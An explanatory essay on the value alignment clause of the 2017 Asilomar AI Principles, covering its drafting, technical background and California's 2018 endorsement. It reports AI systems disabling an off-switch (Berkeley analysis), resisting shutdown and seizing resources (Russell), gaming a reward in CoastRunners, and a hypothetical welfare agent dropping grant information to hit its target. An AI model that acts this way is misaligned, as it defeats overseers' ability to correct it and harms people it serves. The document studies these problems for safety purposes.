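# The value alignment clause of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and its uptake in policy

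## What were the Asilomar AI Principles, and how were they agreed?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, company executives and scholars from other fields agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference in California hosted by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The tenth principle, headed "Value Alignment", is that developers should design highly autonomous AI systems whose "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017). California's Legislature endorsed all 23 principles in 2018. It is harder to establish whether this clause then changed what governments ask of AI systems, and part of the answer depends on what kind of agreement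 was behind it.

### FLI and the conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in March 2014. The Philippine news site Rappler names three founders: Max Tegmark of MIT, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind. The conference booklet, FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), adds the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark.

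The institute first drew wide notice in January 2015, when it held a conference in Puerto Rico and released an open letter on research priorities for AI. The letter called for work on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and its signatories wanted systems that do what people want them to do. An attached twelve-page document divided that work into verification (whether engineers built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security, and control (what anyone can do once a wrongly built system is running). The letter and document requested research but set no norms for developers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) later described this effort as one step, and the next was to find out "what basic principles we could all agree on".

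That attempt took place on 5–8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove. The venue has a history. In 1975 molecular biologists met there to settle safety rules for recombinant DNA, and as Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, recount, "Asilomar" has since served as shorthand for scientists who regulate themselves responsibly. (The name is still in use: Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published an unrelated set after another meeting at the same site.)

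Conn (2017) lists a little over 150 attendees in *Beneficial AI 2017*. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with that list. The guests included researchers and executives from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, many university computer scientists, and staff of institutes that study catastrophic risk. There were also economists, lawyers, philosophers and one Hollywood actor. Few seem to have come from public bodies, though the programme lists an official of a United Nations crime and justice institute and Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Most attendees were American or European.

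### What "alignment" meant to the people in the room

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who signed the principles, explained the worry behind it in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). She said robots will optimize whatever people tell them to optimize, not rise up against humanity, so people need to specify the world they actually want.

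That is technically difficult because, in reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward, a number defined by its engineers, and has no reason to respect anything they forget to include. Researchers at the time had high hopes for inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches how people behave and works out what reward would explain their behaviour. Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, called it the cutting edge of the field in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), but he also listed its problems. People often act against their own values, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they value. Worse, people may not have anything as orderly as a single reward function, and a system that assumes they do could predict their behaviour very well while missing their morality altogether.

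He also reported a more promising idea. A system that treats its reward signal as evidence about a goal, and has only imperfect information about that goal, would not naturally resist being switched off, because the person switching it off may know more about the goal. Technical participants thought this possible, but only if reinforcement learning were rebuilt from the ground up. Nobody yet knew how to assure the value alignment that participants were about to vote for.

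Value alignment was close to the organizers' own work. FLI had been funding research since the Puerto Rico meeting, and a two-day workshop for its grant recipients preceded the main conference. The workshop's first session, on 4 January, was about value learning, or methods by which a machine could find out what people value. Two of the five speakers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, also sat on the conference's scientific organizing committee. The clause therefore looks like a statement of an existing research programme that was included in a list of norms, though this does not identify who wrote it. FLI does not attribute any of the principles to anyone in its account of the drafting.

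### Drafting and voting

FLI's staff began drafting the principles before the conference. They collected existing reports on what society should do about AI, listed the opinions in them ("scores of opinions", in the wording that Rappler copied from FLI's website in 2017), and looked for overlaps so they could reduce the list to a core set. FLI's current account describes the same step in different words, and neither version names the reports. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that the outcome was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. He said Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had recently issued principles of their own.

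FLI then sent the people it had invited a survey asking for improvements and additions. The replies led to what FLI calls a significantly revised list, which participants discussed at Asilomar.

There, small groups went through the principles one by one. They wrote several new ones, reworded others, and produced competing versions of several whose wording they could not agree on. Alexander wrote that a Harvard philosophy professor at his table explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led everyone to what seemed, in hindsight, the obvious answer. Friends at other tables described reactions ranging from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and his girlfriend told him that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". Gizmodo also reported that discussions were often contentious.

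In the last step, FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Alexander's notes end at the table discussions, before this survey. FLI's account gives the threshold but not the score for any principle, the number that failed, or which principles had rival versions. A fuller public record is unlikely to exist because the conference had a confidentiality rule that discouraged reports of who said what. The available record therefore doesn't show whether the clause passed with 91% or 100% support, or whether it beat another wording.

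If everyone on the attendee list voted, 90% support means that no more than about fifteen people withheld support from any principle. That is an achievement in a group that disagreed about where AI was heading and, by Alexander's account, included many researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though it shows only that they could tolerate the same wording.

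But FLI had picked the voters, so the figure measures opinion among its guests. It is weak evidence of what AI researchers at large thought and no evidence of what the public thought, and Blue and Hogan make the invitation-only format central to their case against the principles. The procedure also tended to favour inoffensive wording, because a principle needed the approval of nine people in ten and the drafters could keep rewording it until it got that. Alexander, who attended, thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes". Andrew Maynard, another attendee, studies the governance of new technologies. He and Stilgoe judged the principles good stuff but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie" in a Guardian article of 1 February, *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017). Aguirre treated the looseness of the first principle's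 phrase "beneficial intelligence" as an advantage, telling Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways."

People could also vote for a principle while disliking what it implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and told FLI that he agreed with the principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, a worry he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. Alexander suspected something similar about alignment in particular. He wrote that the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". On this evidence, people at Asilomar accepted the clause very broadly, but how strongly they supported it is unknown.

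### The list and its signatories

FLI sorted the 23 principles into three groups. "Research Issues" (1–5) covers the aim of research, its funding, links with policy-makers, a cooperative culture and avoiding races in which developers cut corners on safety. Alignment first comes up in the second principle, which calls for funding to study, among other things, what set of values AI should align with. "Ethics and Values" (6–18) is the largest group. Its topics include safety, transparency about failures, the responsibility of designers, privacy, shared prosperity, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" (19–23) covers the limits of future AI, catastrophic risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence.

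The clause is in the second group, between the principle on designers' responsibility and one on human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. This placement mattered later because an official in 2018 who found talk of superintelligence too speculative could have rejected the whole last group and still kept the clause, along with the principles on safety and privacy.

None of the 23 principles is binding. Three use the word "must" (on personal data and liberty, on catastrophic risks, and on self-improving systems), while the value alignment clause uses "should". Gizmodo pointed out that the list had no provision for enforcing or updating it, and FLI hoped only that it would provide "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals".

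After the conference, FLI opened the principles for signature on its website. Published totals differ mainly because people copied them at different times. Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 signatories in early 2017, 880 of them AI or robotics researchers. An undated sentence on FLI's own page for the principles gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in total, while a counter at the top of the page shows a later figure of 5,720. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a California Legislature resolution that reproduces the principles, gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 other signatories, which also adds up to 5,720. The same total appears in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, so the count has apparently not changed since 2023.

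The Californian text describes those 3,923 people as leaders in government, industry and academia. FLI lists the non-researchers on its page only as "others", and it invites any visitor to add a name. The researchers' share of signatures fell as the list grew, from about 38% in Gizmodo's count to 31% in the last count. For comparison, FLI's 2015 letter on research priorities has 11,251 signatures, and its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models has 31,810.

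### Four degrees of uptake

Individuals sign the principles. Public bodies can take up a text like the clause in ways that commit them to quite different things.

Endorsement commits a public body to the least. A legislature or ministry declares support for the principles as a set, and need not have considered the tenth, on value alignment. California endorsed the principles in 2018 through a concurrent resolution, a statement adopted by both houses that creates no enforceable duty. Citation requires a little more, because the body refers to the clause in a document written for its own purposes.

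The next degree of uptake after citation is an equivalent item in a trustworthy AI list, which is a public body's official list of properties that AI systems should have, such as safety, transparency and fairness. Blue and Hogan mention many such documents, including the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by the European Union's High-Level Expert Group. An equivalent item would require, in any wording, that a system's goals and behaviour align with human values. An item on safety or on human control would not be enough, because the Asilomar list has separate principles for both (the sixth and the sixteenth) and its drafters evidently thought that the clause added something to them. The highest degree is a legal duty, where a statute or regulation obliges developers to do what the clause only recommends.

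When a policy document endorses or cites the Asilomar principles, their influence is clear. It may not be clear when a document includes alignment in a list or makes it a legal duty, because officials could have taken the idea from the research literature or from AI companies without looking at the 23 principles. A similar requirement counts as uptake of the clause only if there is also some evidence of where the wording came from.

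## What does the value alignment clause ask for?

Principle 10 is a single sentence about the design of highly autonomous AI systems. In the Future of Life Institute's wording, the design should be such that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values", and this standard applies "throughout their operation". The sentence touches on which systems are covered, who has to act, what in the system must align, what it must align with, how sure the alignment must be, and how long it must last, but the list of principles defines none of these. The wording makes more sense alongside the engineering problem behind it, which Stuart Russell had been explaining for some years through the story of King Midas.

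### The King Midas problem

Russell compares the designer of a machine with the wrong objective to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, even when he touched his food and family. The machine pursues its objective brilliantly and does great damage because the objective was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of a household robot whose owner orders a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the owner's cat because nobody had told it that the cat was worth more as a pet than as food.

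Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put the argument in mathematical terms. Suppose *n* variables describe everything a machine can affect, and its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. A machine that optimizes this objective will often push the other variables to extreme values. This happens because variables tend to trade off against one another. If giving up any amount of an unlisted variable buys even a tiny gain in a listed one, the optimizer makes the trade, since the loss counts for nothing in its calculation. People may care a great deal about what it gave up. (The word "often" is needed: where an unlisted variable has no connection with the listed ones, leaving it out does no harm.)

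Something like this had already happened on a small scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Russell expects more capable systems to behave worse, because staying switched on and acquiring resources helps with almost any objective. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, quotes that part of his argument at length.

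In Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), Dragan, Russell's colleague at Berkeley, traced the problem to AI researchers' longstanding assumption that someone would know exactly what utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) to give a machine. Even experts turn out to be bad at specifying one. Her group's proposal was close to the idea Alexander reported from the conference, which was to build a machine that stays uncertain about its objective.

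Russell's group turned this idea into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot's only purpose is to satisfy a person whose wishes it doesn't yet know. The group then used the same kind of game to study the off-switch. The robot can either announce its plan, which gives the person a chance to switch it off, or act without giving her that chance.

An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person would value the plan at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Announcing the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops it if she would value it at −10. So the robot does better by announcing the plan and leaving the switch alone. If its objective instead fixes the plan's value at +10 with certainty, the robot gains nothing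 by announcing the plan and loses 10 whenever she presses the switch. In the Berkeley analysis, this robot disables its off-switch.

The result depends on the person judging well. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, announcing would be worth only 1, and going ahead would be the better choice again. The result also depends on the robot drawing the right conclusion from her behaviour. Besides the obstacles Alexander listed, Gabriel points out that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so observation cannot identify the right one without controversial assumptions about how rational people are.

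### What the wording adds and leaves open

Most of the Asilomar principles that mention AI systems cover them without qualification, but the clause covers only "highly autonomous" ones. A plausible reason is that a very simple machine has no goals to align. In Conn's example, a Roomba vacuum cleaner just executes a procedure, and its designers, not the machine, know that the owner wants a clean floor. But autonomy comes in degrees. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, borrow an account from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that ranges from a single switch responding to its surroundings to networks with so many switches that their behaviour surprises their builders. The Asilomar list doesn't indicate where on such a scale "highly" begins.

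Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, signed the principles but would have cut the word "highly" from this clause. He told Conn (2017), in *Toby Walsh Interview*, that even "a lowly autonomous system" should align with human values. He thought people at the conference treated alignment as a long-term research issue when it was already a problem with "stupid AI systems". His examples were the chatbot Tay, which produced racist and sexist output, and COMPAS, software whose sentencing recommendations in American courts, he said, discriminated against black people. COMPAS only advised judges, so it would fall outside the clause on any ordinary reading of "highly autonomous".

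Francesca Rossi of IBM called the clause the principle closest to her heart in Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), and said it should also cover systems that work closely with people, even where a person makes the final decision. She was thinking of the systems that doctors and other professionals were already using. She said that people need to write down the values they want to focus on for every job and task, and that researchers can then study how to build these into the system.

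The clause also does not specify who should do the work it calls for. The principle just before it, on responsibility, concerns "designers and builders", so they are presumably the people who must act. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave a reason for looking to them. He had heard a speaker at a data science conference say that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows exactly what is in it. The clause gives no task to the organisation that buys the system or the manager who sets its targets. By contrast, Principle 11, on human values, covers how people operate AI systems as well as how they design them. Given the clause's emphasis on design, a system that behaves well only because staff keep correcting its mistakes would not meet the standard.

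The clause asks for both "goals and behaviors" to align. Testers can observe behaviour, but an agent like the one in CoastRunners would pass a behavioural test on any course where finishing the race also brought the best score. Its faulty goal would show only on a course where it did not. Checking goals as well as behaviour should catch such cases in advance, but testers would first have to find out what a trained system's goals are. Gabriel's point about human behaviour applies here too, since many goals fit the same record of good conduct.

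The most demanding words are "can be assured". Principle 6 requires developers to verify safety only "where applicable and feasible", and the clause has no such exception. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the best-known signatories, told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he agreed with everything else in the clause but that "assured" was maybe too strong. He thought that much of what people value is innate, and that machine learning and philosophy might both fail to capture it. He would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". On the related problem of safety, Dragan said that engineers can sometimes prove that a system will respect certain constraints, but that the methods are hard to extend to learned behaviour, and that people who write down one constraint often have something more general in mind.

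Bengio's wording would be easier to follow but also very hard to violate, and without some assurance the clause would be only a statement of good intentions. Dragan's proposal might offer a better compromise. If a machine keeps revising its estimate of what people want, designers cannot vouch at launch for the goals it will have a year later, but they might be able to vouch for how it revises them. The clause leaves open whether that would be enough, what evidence counts as assurance, and who must find that evidence convincing.

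"Throughout their operation" means that a single test before release is not enough, because a system may go on learning or meet conditions its designers did not anticipate. In *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that even the values people agree on change with time. A system in use for a long time could therefore become misaligned without changing itself. Dragan described refining goals as an ongoing process between humans and AI, which implies that a system should follow people's changing wishes. But the clause itself would also allow a system to be held to the values of the year it was built.

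### Whose values?

Yampolskiy's larger complaint was that humanity has no agreed values to encode. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought the aim was obvious ("What else would you do?"), but he said in *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the real challenge was to define the values, given how much people differ in culture and background. *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), which collects the signatories' comments, includes the subheading "Rewrite the Principle?". The critics would not have agreed on a rewrite, since Walsh and Rossi wanted a wider clause and Bengio a softer one, while Ermon and Yampolskiy raised a problem that no change of wording would solve.

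Principle 2 of the same list calls for research into which values AI should align with. People at Asilomar thus approved a design standard while its content was still an open question.

Specialists also disagreed about what the phrase meant. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, who had just attended a workshop and conference on beneficial AI, pressed AI researchers on what they meant by value alignment, and they typically answered "the user's values". That is much narrower than the values of humanity, and amounts to the user's preferences. Rossi similarly said that a person working with an AI system should be sure that its values are aligned to that person. In the contributor's example, an assistant sent to the pharmacy should pay for the medicine, wait its turn and obey the traffic laws, even if its user would rather have the medicine sooner. And if the user is a misanthrope, a system that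 serves his preferences more faithfully is worse for everyone else. Russell later told Noema magazine that nobody he knew in alignment research believed in a single universal set of human values to put into the machine. A machine that learns from many people avoids the mistake of assuming such a set, but someone still has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI ethics and had been an invited participant at the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, refused to sign the principles partly because people have conflicting interests and neither the clause nor Principle 11 contains a way to balance them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argues that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguity reasonably, and he saw little reason in history for such trust. He wanted developers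 to tell everyone the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, whereas the principles' two transparency provisions cover only the causes of harm and decisions in court. He expected the objection that this would help criminals build dangerous systems. He answered that data is a bigger obstacle to them than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret systems by their heavy use of computing and electricity and by the contact with the world that they need for learning.

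Disclosure would not settle whose values should prevail, but it would let outsiders see whose values a developer had chosen. It also offers one answer to who should receive the assurance. It does less about the Midas problem, because a developer can honestly publish an objective that everyone approves of but that leaves out something important. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that it can be hard to explain why a trained model reached a particular decision, so disclosing the means may not reveal the omission either.

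In 2020, Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compared the clause's phrase "human values" with two other descriptions of the same problem: the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose "which we really desire" and a 2018 paper's phrase about a user's intentions. He argued that the three describe different targets, and he distinguishes six in all.

| Target | What the system does | Gabriel's main difficulty |
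|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What a person tells it to do | Midas: literal obedience can be disastrous |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend harm, or act on bad information |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers | People choose things that hurt them or others, and deprived people learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still have cruel aims |
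| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Theft may be in her interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Somebody has to choose the values |

Gabriel agrees with the clause that AI systems should be aligned with values. A system that follows its operator's intentions perfectly might still fail to meet the clause. He thinks researchers should look for a fair way to choose the values, rather than look for the true moral theory and install it. Even if somebody found that theory, reasonable people would go on disagreeing, and building it into powerful machines would impose one group's beliefs on the rest.

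He examines three candidates. The first is to start from principles that people with different outlooks already share, above all human rights. Rights against mistreatment have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. The second is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably want safe AI and some human control, though their choices would depend on the kind of AI. The third is to combine people's actual views, by calculation or by democratic decision. Theorems in social choice theory limit calculation by showing that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some very mild condition of reasonableness. All three candidates assume that people are free and equal.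 Some people reject that value, but it is hard to see what else a fair procedure could start from.

Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and leave the choice of values until later. He argues that reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism, much better than theories built on rights that no gain in the total may override. If he is right, choosing a training method already makes some moral theories easier to implement than others.

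### How the clause differs from neighbouring principles

Principle 2 is easy to distinguish from the value alignment clause because it concerns research funding, and no AI system can comply with it or violate it. The principles on safety, human values and human control are closer in meaning to the clause.

Principle 6 requires AI systems to be safe and secure. A system can meet this standard while pursuing a pointless or second-rate goal. Gabriel likewise observes that AI could be safe and reliable yet far from what people truly want. Principle 11 requires compatibility with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". It is more specific about which values matter than the value alignment clause is, and it applies to all AI systems. But a system can be compatible with these ideals just by not violating them, and so could still have the wrong goal.

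Under Principle 16, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that people have chosen. Yampolskiy thought "value alignment" was just a fancy way of saying that people should keep control of their machines, which would make the clause redundant. But people can choose an objective and still get a result they don't want, as Midas did. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explained this gap with the example of an employee who is told to solve a problem. The boss doesn't add that he mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money, because she relies on assumptions that they share. A machine may lack those assumptions. Yampolskiy came close to this view in the same article. He said that people want to step in where a machine's decisions diverge from their own, and that working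 out where that happens is the unsolved value alignment problem.

A hypothetical case shows how the clause adds a separate requirement. A welfare office uses an autonomous agent to handle benefit claims. The agent reads applications, requests documents, makes decisions, pays claimants and writes to them, and nobody approves individual cases. Officials give it one target, which is to reduce the average number of days a claim stays open while keeping payment errors below 1%.

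The office's standard letter used to mention a separate grant towards school clothes, though no law required it to. Thirty out of every 100 claimants wrote back to ask about the grant, and each enquiry kept a claim open for nine more days, which added 2.7 days to the average. The agent tries different letters, finds that claims close faster when the letter doesn't mention the grant, and stops mentioning it, after which applications for the grant fall almost to nothing.

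The agent is safe in the ordinary sense. It doesn't malfunction or leak data, and its payments are correct. It also respects rights. Every claimant gets the same letter, the reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal, and nobody has a legal right to be told about the grant. Humans are in control too, because officials chose to delegate the letters, chose the objective, and can overrule the agent or shut it down. When they inspect a sample of files, they find nothing wrong, because the effect is visible only across thousands of claims.

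Yet a decent caseworker would have mentioned the grant, and legislators created it for families to use. Use of the grant is one of Russell's unlisted variables, and the agent has driven it nearly to zero. So the agent's goal and behaviour both differ from what most people would want of a welfare office. Officials could add the grant to the target, but they couldn't be sure they hadn't forgotten something else.

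Someone could argue that the case falls under Principle 6 because the agent did harm families, or under Principle 11 because dignity includes being told about available help. The more broadly one reads those principles, the less the clause adds to them. The verdict also depends on whose values count. Suppose ministers are pleased because fewer grants save money. The agent is then doing what the people in charge of it want, but the families who miss out would call it misaligned, and the clause provides no way to decide between them.

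## What did the California Legislature endorse in 2018?

The California Legislature endorsed the value alignment clause word for word, but only as one of 23 principles in a single resolution. Kevin Kiley, a Republican in the Assembly (the lower house), introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) on 5 April 2018. Both houses had adopted it by the end of August, with no recorded votes against.

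### The text

The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) opens with recitals, the "whereas" paragraphs in which legislators give their reasons. The first two describe AI's recent progress and the fields it may disrupt, such as healthcare and law. The third, which is closer in meaning to the value alignment clause, predicts large gains in well-being so long as people develop AI in a way that "ensures security, reliability, and consonance with human values". The rest introduce the Asilomar conference, set out all 23 principles in full, and report that more than 1,200 leading AI researchers had endorsed them by March 2018.

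The phrase "consonance with human values" is the closest match to the clause outside the list of principles. It is broader in that it covers all AI, as Toby Walsh had wanted the clause to do. It also keeps some of the sense of "assured", since development has to ensure the consonance. But it does not mention a system's goals, and it could equally summarize Principle 11, on compatibility with dignity, rights and cultural diversity. It also appears in a recital, which gives a reason for the Legislature's decision and is not part of what the two houses resolved.

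In a single sentence, the Legislature declares its support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for both developing AI and making public policy about it. The resolution's only instruction, in a second "resolved" paragraph, is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley for distribution.

The one sentence of support covers some matters far from ordinary state business, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons and the purpose of superintelligence. Legislators did not rank the principles or comment on any of them. *ACR 215*, a page on the bill-tracking site Open States, lists an introduced version and two final versions but no amended one, so neither house seems to have changed the wording of the clause or of any other principle.

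### What a concurrent resolution can do

A concurrent resolution needs approval from both houses but not from the governor. ACR 215 went straight from the Legislature to the Secretary of State, who filed it on 7 September. The San Mateo Daily Journal noted that a 2023 concurrent resolution on AI did not need the governor's approval.

Such a resolution can have force inside the Legislature. Digital Democracy's *SCR 38* describes one that set rules for recording and broadcasting legislative meetings. California's constitution allows the two houses to make those rules by statute or by a concurrent resolution approved by two-thirds of the members of each house. Legislators also use concurrent resolutions for much lighter purposes. The Assembly Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Agenda* (2018) includes ACR 225, which declared 6 June "Secure Your Load Day" in California.

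ACR 215 did not use even the Legislature's internal power. It set no rule for how committees should handle AI bills, requested no report and created no body to study the subject. If a company had sold California the welfare agent described earlier, the resolution would not have required it to test or document anything new. A family that missed the school clothes grant would have gained no right to complain. By comparison, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the same Legislature passed and the governor signed in 2018, was a statute, which can oblige companies to act.

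The Future of Life Institute blurred this difference in its announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which begins by claiming that the state "unanimously adopted legislation in support of" the principles. Legislation normally means law, and ACR 215 is not a law, though the mistake is easy to make because its official citation is "Res. Chapter 206, Statutes of 2018". "The State of California" is also too broad, since only the Legislature acted. The announcement later acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations" and accurately describes the vote as a show of support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on liability for harm by AI, likewise describes the principles as "aspirational rather than prescriptive".

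### Why Kiley brought it

Kiley wanted the Legislature to start talking about AI as a whole. He told the news site Techwire (Nick-Kearney, *Kiley*) that his colleagues had so far considered AI only "in a fairly limited and narrow way", although he expected it to fundamentally change nearly every policy area. He pointed out that the principles call for dialogue with legislators (Principle 3) and said he was using the resolution "to begin that dialogue, to put some of these issues on people's radar". He also stressed that the signatories included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple.

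Kiley's early backers were FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment. He told Techwire that the 23 principles were meant to make AI safe, "consistent with human values" and as beneficial to people as possible. This is the best evidence that the idea behind the clause mattered to the resolution's author, but it is not strong, because the phrase, like the recital, fits Principle 11 equally well, and Kiley did not talk about the goals of autonomous systems.

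By the time the Senate voted, he was also presenting the resolution as good for business. In FLI's announcement, he said recognising shared values would help "to reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI while spreading the benefits widely. The following spring, *State government* (2019), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his next AI bill, quoted him calling ACR 215 "only the first step".

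FLI made larger claims for the endorsement. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder, called it "a historic step towards the advancement of beneficial AI". Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's work on AI policy, said that California's official support helped to establish a framework of values shared by policymakers and AI researchers, and she encouraged other governments to follow. The announcement discusses Principle 3 by number and mentions facial recognition, drone surveillance, disinformation and dangerous races between developers, but not value alignment. FLI had convened the Asilomar conference and funded research on value alignment, yet it did not present the vote as support for the clause.

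### How it passed

LegiScan's *CA ACR215* gives the history and votes, and Digital Democracy's *ACR 215* lists four hearings with their lengths.

| Date in 2018 | Stage | Result | Length listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduces the resolution | – | – |
| 19 June | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | 10–0 | 20 minutes |
| 25 June | Full Assembly | Adopted, no count given | 6 minutes |
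| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5–0, two not voting | 31 minutes |
| 30 August | Full Senate | 39–0, one not voting | 5 minutes |
| 7 September | Secretary of State files it as Resolution Chapter 206 | – | – |

Members of both parties supported the resolution at every stage. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows seven Democrats and three Republicans voting for it in the Assembly committee, including Kiley, the committee's vice chair. Three Democrats and two Republicans approved it in Senate Judiciary. According to Open States' *Vote on ACR 215*, the two senators who did not vote there were the Democrats Henry Stern and Robert Hertzberg. They probably did not oppose the resolution, since only one senator failed to vote for it on the floor, which means at least one of the two supported it there. There is no count for the full Assembly, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's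 *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis of a near-identical later resolution, confirms that nobody in either house voted no.

LegiScan lists 73 sponsors of ACR 215 (Kiley and 72 coauthors) and labels 52 of them Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent. The party split in 2018 may have been slightly different, because some of LegiScan's labels are from later years. For example, it lists Anna Caballero and Susan Eggman as senators, but the California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2018) includes both on the Assembly's roll for June 2018. Ballotpedia's *2018 California legislative session* gives the Assembly 80 seats, 25 of them Republican, so about nine in ten members sponsored the resolution, including the Democratic Speaker, Anthony Rendon, and the Republican leader, Brian Dahle.

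### How much support for the clause?

Other resolutions passed by similar margins. LegiPlex, another bill tracker, shows that the Senate adopted a different concurrent resolution by the same 39–0 vote on the same day. It also lists one that passed 38–0 and one for Secure Your Load Day that passed the Senate 36–1 in June. Three resolutions are a small sample, but they suggest that senators seldom opposed measures of this kind, whatever their content.

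If so, the unanimous vote is very weak evidence that senators cared about the clause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resolution like ACR 215 has a 95% chance of passing unopposed if most senators care about value alignment, and a 90% chance if none of them has read Principle 10. The vote then multiplies the odds that they cared by 95/90, or about 1.06, so someone who thought this unlikely before the vote should still think it unlikely.

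Members could vote for ACR 215 without adding their names, so coauthorship is better evidence of support than a vote, but perhaps only slightly, because many of the 72 coauthors may have joined Kiley only when the resolution reached the floor. The Assembly recorded a revision of the coauthors on 25 June, the day it adopted the resolution. It did the same for the Secure Your Load Day resolution on the day it passed, and LegiPlex has the same entry for another resolution adopted on 25 June, so signing on at that stage seems to have been common practice.

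Support for the value alignment clause is also hard to infer from the vote because legislators voted on all 23 principles together. At Asilomar, each principle needed 90% approval separately, so a participant could reject the clause and keep the others. A legislator who liked the principles on privacy and safety, had no opinion on value alignment, and thought superintelligence was science fiction could still vote yes, because the resolution required no action. Voting no would have been harder to explain, since it would have looked like opposing safe AI. If the members had read the list, the result shows that none of them disliked the clause, or any other principle, enough to oppose the list on the record.

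It is unknown whether anyone discussed the value alignment clause. Digital Democracy's hearing lengths add up to about an hour, but it is unclear what members spent that time on. Open States has no related documents for the resolution, such as a committee analysis.

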